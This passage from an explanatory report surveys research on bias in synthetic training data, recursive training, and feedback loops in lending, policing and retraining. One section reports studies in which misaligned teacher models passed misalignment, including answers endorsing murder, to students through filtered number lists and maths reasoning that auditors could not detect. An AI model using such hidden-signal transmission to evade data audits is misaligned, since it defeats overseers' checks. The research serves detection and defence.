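The evidence on groups does not quite fit their account. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in most professions, including software engineering, yet the fine-tuned model became less accurate for women. A shortage of women in the generated data therefore cannot be the reason. Steed and colleagues similarly found that balancing the pronouns in their biographies hardly changed the gaps.

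Each mismatch suggested a remedy. To deal with values, Li and colleagues put a sentence in front of each generated example warning that it might contain bias. This worked best on gender bias and on classification, and it helped more with salaries than with hiring. For groups, they replaced words such as "Arabic" with a blank. That had noticeable effects when only 5% of the data were generated, but less as the ratio rose, probably because subtler cues remained in the text. For distributions, they added a penalty to the training objective:

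penalty = (average representation of real examples − average representation of generated examples)²

The penalty helped most when the generated and real text were far apart and the task was coarse, such as classification. It makes only their averages match, so generated examples can still differ from real ones in how they treat a particular group. None of the three remedies worked for every task and type of bias.

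### Repeated training on a model's own biographies

Li and colleagues added new human-written data in every round. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied what happens when a model's own writing takes over, a feedback loop that other researchers have analysed mathematically. They used 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. After training the model once on the human biographies, they compared three regimes:

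- **Recursive training.** In each round, the model writes new biographies and then continues training on them.
- **Iterative regeneration.** The latest model writes the biographies, but each round of training begins again from the same starting model.
- **Human-only training.** The model keeps training on the original biographies, which provides a control.

The model wrote biographies in one of two ways. In *seeded* generation, it received the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human-written biography and wrote the rest, about half of the text on average. In *few-shot* generation, it received three human-written biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

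To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues showed the model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They then combined the gaps in true positive rates:

equal-opportunity gap = √[average over professions of (true positive rate for men − true positive rate for women)²]

Squaring prevents a gap that favours men in one profession from cancelling one that favours women in another. The gap was 10.3 points in the original model and 13.2 after the first training on human biographies, so human text had already added some bias. The table shows the later results for recursive training and the control. Each cell gives the equal-opportunity gap, then the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

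| Further rounds | Human-only | Seeded | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability, an early failure they call *fairness collapse*. Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. In the seeded runs, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap grew. But they computed it on each round's training data, about half of which the model had written, so the improvement may only mean that the text had become more predictable. Perplexity also fell to 12.0 in the human-only runs, where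 the model trained on the same biographies repeatedly.

MMLU is a better test of the claim and partly supports it. After one seeded round, the gap had grown by 2.7 points and the MMLU score had barely changed. By the third round, however, the MMLU score had fallen by 6.6 points, and the largest rise in the gap came only after that. The 2.7-point increase is also not very large, since the gap in the human-only runs varied by up to 1.9 points across rounds.

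In the control, four further rounds of training on human biographies reduced the model's MMLU score to 34.6, close to the 33.8 that followed four seeded rounds. Most of the lost ability therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of texts, whoever wrote them. The gap, however, reached 20.4 points with seeded text and never exceeded 13.2 with human text. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the generated text itself made the model less fair.

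Iterative regeneration supports the claim about timing better than the recursive runs do. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 points with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text, while MMLU had fallen only to 39.1 and 37.3. With few-shot text, the model's accuracy at naming professions rose slightly, from 80.1% to 81.8%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

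The recovery in the few-shot recursive runs is probably not real. By the fifth round, the model's MMLU score was at the level of guessing and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that guessed on every biography would have no gap. The bias had also moved between professions. The gap for attorneys fell from 44 points in the second round to almost zero in the fifth, but by then the model was 25 points less likely to recognise a male teacher than a female one, a gap that had been under one point at the start.

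Proskurina and colleagues also argue that recursive training amplifies associations already present in the data. The results for nurses and professors are consistent with this. In the seeded runs, the gap against men widened from 9 points to 43 for nurses, and the gap against women widened from 22 to 31 for professors. But the small gap for surgeons disappeared. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, the preference rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first seeded round but ended at 55.6%.

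The model has 0.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the biographies cover only gender and occupation in English. Larger models may tolerate training on their own text for longer. They may also write text that looks more like the human original, which would make the bias in it harder to notice.

### Traits in data that never mention them

An auditor could check the biographies by counting pronouns or comparing the descriptions of men and women. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested data that seemed to contain nothing for an auditor to find. They gave a teacher model a trait, had it produce data on an unrelated subject, and removed anything that might refer to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student, which started from the same model as the teacher,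 on the remaining data. They use the term *subliminal learning* for cases where the student still acquires the trait.

In the simplest experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They generated 30,000 answers, discarded any that were not properly formatted numbers, and trained a student model on 10,000 of the remainder. When asked for its favourite animal in fifty different ways, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable change, and numbers from teachers instructed to love other animals did not make students favour owls.

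The misalignment experiments are more worrying. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher this way from GPT-4.1, along with two controls. One control was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but with requests that explicitly asked for the flaws for educational purposes, and it did not become misaligned.

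| Data from the teacher | Planted trait | What the filter removed | Result in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | Favourite animal or tree | Anything except numbers in the right format | "Owl" rose from 12% to over 60% |
| Python code | Favourite animal or tree | The name itself, then anything GPT-4.1 judged to be a subtle reference | Named the teacher's favourite far more often |
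| Lists of numbers | Misalignment | Wrong formats and 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | About 10% of answers misaligned; controls under 1% |
| Reasoning on school maths problems | Misalignment | Wrong answers and anything GPT-4.1 rated as suspicious | About 8% of answers misaligned; controls under 1% |

Some of the misaligned answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity, although the training data consisted of correct solutions to problems about bakeries and shoe prices. The evaluation questions ended with a request for a format similar to that of the training data, which made the effect larger. The 8% and 10% figures therefore don't estimate how often such a student would give misaligned answers in ordinary use.

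The filters may have missed clues to the teacher's traits. The one for the maths problems was strict, removing 56% of the misaligned teacher's answers, compared with 12% and 23% for the controls. But GPT-4.1's scores barely distinguished the misaligned teacher from an aligned one, so GPT-4.1 could have let clues through. Cloud and colleagues therefore had people read the most frequent outputs and used a model to classify the data by trait, which it did no better than chance. They also put the training examples into the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the preference did not appear. A hidden reference to owls is hard to imagine in the number lists, where the filter allowed only 16 characters.

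The traits in these experiments were preferences for animals and trees, and broad misalignment, not demographic biases. A tendency to rate one group's loan applications lower might pass through unrelated data in the same way, but Cloud and colleagues did not test that, and they leave open which traits can be transmitted. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, with a teacher that favoured Catholicism, but they measured how often students expressed that preference, not whether the students treated Catholics and others differently.

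### The proof for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also prove that a student which starts from the same weights as its teacher will tend to move in the teacher's direction, whatever data it trains on. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x. The teacher takes one small training step and moves by εd, where d is the direction that reduces its *loss*, the measure of error it trains on, and ε is a small number. The student then takes one step toward imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs. For a student that minimises half the squared difference between the outputs, the argument goes as follows:

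1. The teacher's output for x has changed by about εJ(x)d, where J(x) is a matrix that records how fast each output changes with each weight.
2. The student still has the original weights, so this change is the whole difference between its output and the teacher's.
3. The student's step to reduce that difference is proportional to s, where s ≈ ε × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d.
4. The inner product of the two directions is s · d ≈ ε × average of |J(x)d|², which cannot be negative because it is an average of squares.

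The inner product of two directions is positive if they point broadly the same way and zero if they are at right angles. So the student moves either toward the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's direction. If the inner product is positive, a small enough step also reduces the student's error on the teacher's original task. The proof extends to the loss that language models normally use by replacing the plain square with a matrix that also cannot produce a negative result.

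The argument does not depend on the meaning of x, but step 2 requires the two models to start with the same weights. Otherwise, the difference in their outputs would include everything else that distinguishes them, which would obscure the small change from the teacher's training.

The theorem does not guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait. In the lender's two-weight model, suppose the teacher's step changes the income weight by 0.2 and the district weight by −1. If none of the student's inputs mention the district, only its income weight moves, as in the earlier fine-tuning example. The inner product is positive, but the student has not acquired the bias against the district. This is much less likely in a deep network, where the same weights help produce the responses to both numbers and animals.

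The language-model experiments also go beyond what the theorem covers, because their students took many training steps, learned from sampled answers instead of the teacher's full probabilities, and never saw the answers that the filter had removed. Cloud and colleagues came closer to the theorem's conditions with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave it 50 extra outputs unrelated to digits and trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student could then classify real digits with high accuracy, but only if it had the teacher's starting weights or had first learned to imitate the teacher's initial outputs.

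### How the trait gets into the data

Later work disagrees about the mechanism. *Steering* means adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that an instruction such as "you love owls" works much like such a vector and that the student learns the vector from the data. In its experiments, steering could not induce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and these preferences did not pass to students either. Across traits, success at steering and success at passing the trait to students had a correlation of 0.75.

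Two later papers cast doubt on parts of this account. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a similar correlation but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compared steered teachers with teachers that were only prompted. Only the students of steered teachers developed something like the steering vector, even when students of prompted teachers acquired the preference just as strongly.

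Hadley and Gultepe propose instead that the trait reaches the data through accidental connections among the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the numbers carried a faint but meaningful association, such as the one between cats and nine lives, the noise should have obscured it. But transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait, though it does not show that they carry all of it in an unaltered model.

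At least part of the signal can lie in simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then created new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the small Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. In OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had also found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so order must matter too. An auditor can easily count numbers, but to tell whether a frequency is unusual, the auditor has to know which model produced the lists and compare them with what that model produces without the trait.

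Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain that looking for a few bad examples may not work because many small effects add up, and no single example needs to look suspicious. They scored each list of numbers by how much more probable it was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. The score correlated only weakly with the effect of a single example (0.05 to 0.27). When they grouped examples by score and trained for 200 steps, its correlation with the student model's total movement toward the trait was much higher (0.77 to 0.85).

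They also tried to keep the student from drifting toward the trait during training by measuring the drift and penalising the student when it left a narrow range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of malicious responses fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the number task. However, the developer must specify the trait in advance, and a lender that already knew which bias to look for could test for it directly.

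The training method has a large effect on how much bias carries over. Many companies fine-tune with *low-rank adapters*, which leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones. This limits how much the model can change, but it can make the transfer of bias stronger. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student with full fine-tuning did so 3% of the time. Penalties on large changes to the weights also strengthened the transfer, as did more unique examples, but repeating the same examples did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suspect that these constraints push the student toward simpler solutions and that adopting the teacher's preference is the simpler solution. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer,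 since Tang and colleagues observed it in a small Pythia model trained that way.

The effect extends beyond text and preferences. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher passed its preferences to a student through an unrelated task involving numbers in images, and the transfer grew stronger with more data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same for a skill. A model that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's 26.6%.

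### Transfer between different models

In the *Nature* study, traits passed reliably only between models with the same initialization. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, could not pass its preferences to GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only two different models that could pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to a shared initialization, citing an interview with an OpenAI developer.

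Liu and colleagues tried to increase transfer between different models by using each student's original model to select the 10,000 lists, out of 40,000, with the strongest signal for the trait. The trait still hardly transferred between models. After training on lists from a misaligned Qwen teacher, a Qwen student gave malicious responses 45% of the time, but Llama and Gemma students did so less than 1% of the time.

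Tang and colleagues had more success, with smaller models and a much more systematic search. They trained thousands of students under different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives, for those students only, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
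|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, although the *Nature* study had suggested it might be, but it makes a very large difference in practice. A lender that fine-tunes a model on text from the same model family probably takes a greater risk than one that uses text from an unrelated family.

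Ordinary prose may carry a bias even between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe *phantom transfer*, in which a biased teacher answers everyday instructions and a filter deletes any answer that seems to reveal the preference. Other researchers have found that these data can affect students from different model families. Follow-up studies attribute this to subtle traces of meaning that survive the filter, which people and language models can often spot. So a trait may pass between unrelated models when the text still contains traces of it, and between related models even without them.

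### What a record of synthetic data has to contain

A lender that checks a file of synthetic applications for biased wording and finds none still knows little about what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and data came from, as well as how the models behave. At a minimum, the lender's record would have to identify the exact model that wrote the applications and its model family. The family can be hard to establish. Even for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were among the most widely used models of their time, the evidence of common ancestry was a remark in a podcast.

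Knowing which model generated the data also makes it possible to detect inherited bias. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) worked backwards from lists of numbers to the instruction that had produced them. They searched for the instruction that would make the lists most probable under the original model, first as a set of numerical values and then as text. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instruction named the same animal as the original. An earlier method of the same type succeeded in 17, and the other types of search they tried never succeeded. The method needs the weights of the model that generated the data, so it would be of little use to a lender with a file of unknown origin.

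The record should also include the instruction, because in most of these experiments only the instruction distinguished a biased teacher from a normal one. The name "Llama 3.1 8B" would describe both. For teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning, the record should include the fine-tuning data instead. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at either the beginning or the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of the preference. Testing the teachers' own behaviour would not have revealed this difference.

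A model can also influence data that it did not write. In *logit-linear selection*, a biased model chooses examples from an existing dataset, and a student trained on those examples can acquire the bias. Feng and colleagues tested this method, as did Hu and colleagues, who note that the effect passes between different models. If the lender used a language model to discard "low-quality" applications written by real people, that model would belong in the record too.

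Such a record would show where the synthetic applications came from, but not whether they produced a gap. To test that, the lender could follow Cloud and colleagues' control experiment. It would have the same model answer the same requests without the suspect instruction, fine-tune a second copy on the result, and compare the two copies' decisions. The lender could do this only if it had recorded the requests, the filter's rules and the model version, and if the vendor still offered that version.

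## Mathematical models of how using a system changes its bias

Bias in a base model or a synthetic dataset is there before the lender makes a single decision. Once the lender starts using its model, the decisions themselves can change the fairness gap, even if nobody alters the model. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcomes or the data that follow. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on feedback and sorted the loops by what the decision changes:

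| What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Who applies | A group with low admission rates stops applying to a college |
| The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| The person's recorded features | A credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default |
| The outcome | A high interest rate, set because of a high predicted risk, makes default more likely |
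| The training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to |

Mathematical models usually isolate one or two of these effects so that their consequences can be proved. The proofs don't establish whether a particular lender or hospital meets the assumptions.

### How treatment changes the error rates of a fixed model

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, study models that predict outcomes to guide decisions. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients at risk of a complication, and doctors treat some of them. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without, but the hospital observes only one.

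The argument needs two assumptions. A patient's recorded outcome depends on the treatment that patient received, and not on anyone else's. The patients also stay the same kinds of people after deployment, with the same responses to treatment, so only the doctors' decisions change. For a patient whose probability of treatment is π:

observed risk = (1 − π) × (risk without treatment) + π × (risk with treatment)

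The model flags the same share of each group in use as it did in training, because that share depends on the patients' characteristics and the model, and neither has changed. A model that flagged two groups at equal rates in training will therefore still do so. Error rates and predictive values can change, because they compare the flags with outcomes, and treatment changes the outcomes.

Suppose the model flags 40 of 100 patients in each of two groups. Without treatment, half of the flagged patients would suffer the complication, and treatment halves that risk. Six unflagged patients in each group also suffer it. Before deployment, nobody gets the treatment. Afterwards, doctors treat 80% of flagged patients in group A and 40% in group B. The risk among flagged patients falls to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30% in group A, and to 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40% in group B.

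| | Before, each group | After, group A | After, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Flagged patients who suffer the complication | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| True positive rate | 20 of 26 (77%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 74 (27%) | 28 of 82 (34%) | 24 of 78 (31%) |

On all three outcome-based measures in the table, the model now looks more accurate for group B, which gets less help. This disparity comes from unequal treatment, so an auditor would not find its source in the training data. The outcomes that matter to patients are worse in group B, which has ten more complications per hundred flagged patients than group A.

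Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging the model against the outcome each patient would have had without treatment. By that standard, the predictive value is still 50% in both groups. The hospital has to estimate this value because it cannot observe how treated patients would have fared without treatment. If doctors chose at random which flagged patients to treat, the untreated ones would be a representative sample. If they treat the sickest first, the untreated patients are healthier than average, and the hospital needs a record of whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The hospital could not make the estimate from a decision log that omits treatment.

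In Mishler and Dalmasso's simulation, the treatment is a loan, which multiplies a person's odds of becoming a homeowner by ten. One predictor, based on income, began with equal predictive values for men and women. Loan officers then approved more applicants from the poorer group who were predicted not to own a home. More of these applicants became homeowners, so the predictor became less accurate for that group. A second predictor was based on a random number. When officers approved more people in the poorer group with high numbers, those people became more likely to own homes, and the predictor's accuracy improved.

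### Retraining on a model's own labels

If the hospital retrains its model on these altered outcomes, the next version will reflect the effects of treatment. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses a simpler case, in which a model's own labels enter its training data. Its example is a service that tags photographs. Some users accept the model's tags and others write their own, and the developer later collects both from the web. In each round the training set gains m examples with human labels and k with the current model's labels, and the developer retrains from scratch on everything collected so far.

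The result depends on a property called *consistent calibration*, which differs from the calibration of scores. It concerns a chosen bias statistic, such as the share of pictures tagged as female. A training method is consistently calibrated with error δ if, on average, the model's labels match the bias of its training data to within δ. This has to hold for any labelling of the same kinds of input. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, then in every round:

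|bias of the human labels − bias of the model's labels| ≤ ((m + k) ÷ m) × δ

Bias stops growing when each new batch of data is as biased as the existing data. Suppose each round of training adds δ = 2 points of bias, and the model labels 80% of the new examples while people label the rest. If the training data are 8 points above the human level, the model trained on them will be 10 points above it. The next batch then averages 80% × 10 + 20% × 0 = 8 points above the human level, the same as the existing data, so the bias stays constant. The model's excess of 10 points is five times δ, which matches the multiplier, (m + k) ÷ m = 5. If people labeled half the new examples, the multiplier would be 2.

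The invented lender retrains each January on its own automated decisions, so m is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The same is true of a language model that trains only on its own biographies. If the lender sent a random fifth of applications to its officers, the multiplier would be 5, but this would only keep the model close to the officers' practice. Any bias the officers already had would not count as amplification. The lender would also need a lineage record showing which labels came from officers and which from the model.

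Training a model to be accurate can give it a large δ. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of women in hospital clothes who could be either nurses or doctors, with twice as many nurses. The most accurate rule is to tag every picture "nurse", which is right 67% of the time but removes the doctors from the next dataset. A model that tags a random two-thirds as nurses keeps the proportions but is right only 56% of the time.

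They tested the bound on pictures and text, retraining for between 13 and 90 rounds:

| Bias measured | Model's share of new labels | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled "dog" (half of the true labels) | 80% | Up 0.8 points |
| Pictures labelled "dog" | 50% | Up 0.3 points |
| People labelled female in activities where people labelled about 70% female | 80% | 90% to 97% |
| The same activities | 50% | 90% to 95% |
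| Quotation marks per text, words drawn at random by probability | 80% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, search for the most probable text | 80% | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The dog experiment stayed well within the bound. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points with 80% model labels and 2.4 points with 50%, because the dataset kept growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen improvement. In the gender experiment, most of the amplification came before any feedback. The first model, trained entirely on human labels, had already raised the figure from 70% to 90%. With an initial error that large, the bound soon exceeded 100% and became uninformative. Activities with mostly male labels became more male at the same time, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

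The text experiment used GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model generated text by searching for the most probable output, the results exceeded the bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it, and this search has no calibration guarantee. Toxic output changed much less, staying at 14.5% with random sampling and falling to 11.5% with the search, although 23% of the human text was toxic. Training the model five times as long, so that it overfitted, cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but a quarter of its five-token sequences then appeared in the training data, up from 11%.

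### When only selected cases produce data

Taori and Hashimoto assume that every picture gets a label. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, consider a system that gets no data from places it does not select. Each day, one police officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. Any crime the officer discovers is added to that area's record. The assumptions favor the system, because the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both areas.

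The process works like drawing a ball from an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area, then returning it and sometimes adding another of the same colour. If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend on the starting records. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every long-run split is equally likely, so the system has no tendency to settle on an even split even though the crime rates are equal.

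If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second area. That area's share of new records is always slightly above its share of patrols (52.4% at an even split, 90.8% at 90% of patrols), and the difference accumulates. This can take a very long time, though. If the records followed their average course from an even split, the second area's record would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before the area received 90% of patrols. The theorem gives the direction of the error but little information about its size in any given year.

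The error appears much sooner when the differences are larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. The area with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the urn model it was receiving nearly all of them within 1,000 simulated days. These runs also let old records fade, to imitate the commercial system PredPol, but results without fading were similar.

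Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer goes, so they dampen the feedback loop. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight lowers the second area's long-run share from 100% to 53.6%, close to the correct share of 52.4%. This result depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that residents do not.

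The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If an area gets 90% of patrols, the system drops 90% of the crimes discovered there. With a share of patrols x in the first area and crime rates λ₁ and λ₂, the expected additions become:

- First area: x × λ₁ × (1 − x)
- Second area: (1 − x) × λ₂ × x

The patrol shares cancel, leaving the ratio of the true rates. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its predictions fluctuated widely around the correct split.

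A lender could correct its repayment records in a similar way, but only if every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. A fixed cut-off gives people below it no chance, so they have no repayment records to weight. In recommender systems, only recommended items get feedback, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how this distorts the test data used for evaluation as well as the training data.

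### Loans that change later applicants

The crime rates in the urn model never change, however many patrols an area gets. Borrowers do change. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score, default lowers it, and refusal leaves it alone. They assume that the lender knows each applicant's probability of repayment, ρ, and approves everyone above a cut-off, which can differ by group. In their simulations a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default costs 150:

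expected change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

Applicants gain on average from a loan only when ρ, their probability of repaying it, is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs ρ to be above 80% to make money on average. Applicants with ρ between two-thirds and 80% would therefore gain on average from loans that lose the lender money.

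Take a group in which a fifth of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, a fifth have 75%, and the rest have 50%. The lender approves the best applicants first:

| Share of the group approved | Average score change across the whole group |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 60% | +6.75 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

A lender that maximises profit approves 20% of applicants from one group. Approving 40% would help the group. But if a fairness rule makes the lender match the 80% approval rate of a much larger group, the smaller group's average score falls, and it enters the next round slightly worse off.

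Liu and colleagues prove that requiring either equal approval rates or equal true positive rates can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the groups' scores and sizes. Requiring equal true positive rates can even lead the lender to approve fewer members of that group than it would without the rule. Maximising profit never lowers a group's average score in this model, but that is because the model assumes the lender is more cautious than the borrower needs to be.

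They also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but requiring equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered it. If the lender's scores inherit a bias that underestimates a group's ability to repay, the lender makes too few loans to that group to begin with, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

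In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extend the model to the lender's next round of decisions. Approving an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender very little, and if the applicant repays, the lender gains a more reliable customer. In simulations with the same credit data, they tried policies that gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1. When repayment added 75 points to an applicant's credit score, every policy with a weight below about 0.19 did worse than some fairer policy that cost the lender no more and was no less fair after deployment. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants had dropped from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for White applicants had not changed.

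The result held when the fairness aim was to reduce the refusal rate of the worse-off group. When the aim was to make refusal rates equal, the lender also refused more White applicants, and its losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

A gain for the lender is also weak evidence of a gain for borrowers. Under the cost rule in these simulations, whether a slightly lower cut-off benefits the lender does not depend on the penalty for default, because the lender can refuse a defaulter next time at no cost. Measuring the lender's performance by accuracy weakens the evidence further. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated loans that could only lower scores, and accuracy improved as lending to Black applicants expanded, because the new borrowers defaulted, their scores dropped, and the model could then correctly refuse more of them.

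### When a loop amplifies, preserves or reduces a gap

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles down. The outcome has one part that does not depend on the model and another that follows the model's last prediction. Hardt's example is a video platform, where watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform shows it. If the feedback is equally strong for two groups and the mix of people within each stays the same, the gap between their average predictions follows a simple rule:

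next gap = s + b × current gap

Here s is the gap that would exist without the model and b is the strength of the feedback. With s at 4 points and a first model that reproduces it exactly:

| Feedback b | Gap in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4 | Stays at 4 |
| 0.5 | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | Settles at 8 |
| 1 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 4, 2, 3, 2.5 | Settles at about 2.7 |

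Negative feedback occurs when people act against the prediction, as when drivers crowd onto a route that an app had predicted would be clear.

Under this rule, with b at 0.5, bias in the first model fades, while bias that keeps entering from outside the model, such as from a continuing practice in the branches, ends up twice as large. If a purchased base model starts the lender at 20 points, retraining brings the gap down to 14, 11 and 9.5, and eventually to the same 8. Hardt describes the part that does not depend on the model as a "stable signal", such as quality, but a persistent prejudice would behave the same way in the mathematics.

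Feedback can also create a gap where none existed. Suppose two groups make videos that would each get 10 minutes of watch time without the platform's influence. If b is 0.2 for one group and 0.6 for the other, retraining settles at 12.5 minutes for the first and 25 for the second.

Regularization can stop runaway growth. A penalty of strength p divides the right-hand side of the rule by 1 + p, so retraining settles even when b is above 1, if p is greater than b − 1. However, the penalty shrinks all predictions, including differences that are accurate.

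A feedback loop may settle on the wrong answer. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment in which an image classifier's predictions altered the labels it then trained on. Average accuracy on the affected class ended between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the loop ran. The training error rose briefly, then fell and remained bounded, so a developer who watched only that error would have thought the model was recovering.

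### Assumptions that real systems break

Hardt's result allows a model to change how often each kind of case appears, but assumes that every kind keeps appearing. A lender with a fixed cut-off violates that assumption once it trains on repayment data, which exists only for approved applicants. Taori and Hashimoto assume that the model has not influenced the human labels, which may not be true when loan officers see the model's score before they decide. They also assume that human behaviour stays constant over time.

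The lending models require knowing how a decision will affect a person's later score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead uses records of what happened after an existing model's predictions, which the lender would need to have kept. Liu and colleagues make the convenient assumption that refusing a loan does no harm, but they acknowledge that a refused application may slightly lower a real credit score. They also expect the wider economy to matter more than lending decisions over longer periods.

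Real systems usually contain several loops, and their combined effect can differ from what any single model predicts. Pagan and colleagues describe speech-recognition products that work poorly for non-native speakers. Those users stop using them, so the developer receives recordings mainly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. The lender could also lose applicants this way, but its figures would improve. If the weaker applicants in group B stop applying after a few refusals, the approval rate among the remaining applicants rises and the measured gap shrinks, even though no more members of the group are getting loans.

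## Observed bias in systems and records followed over time

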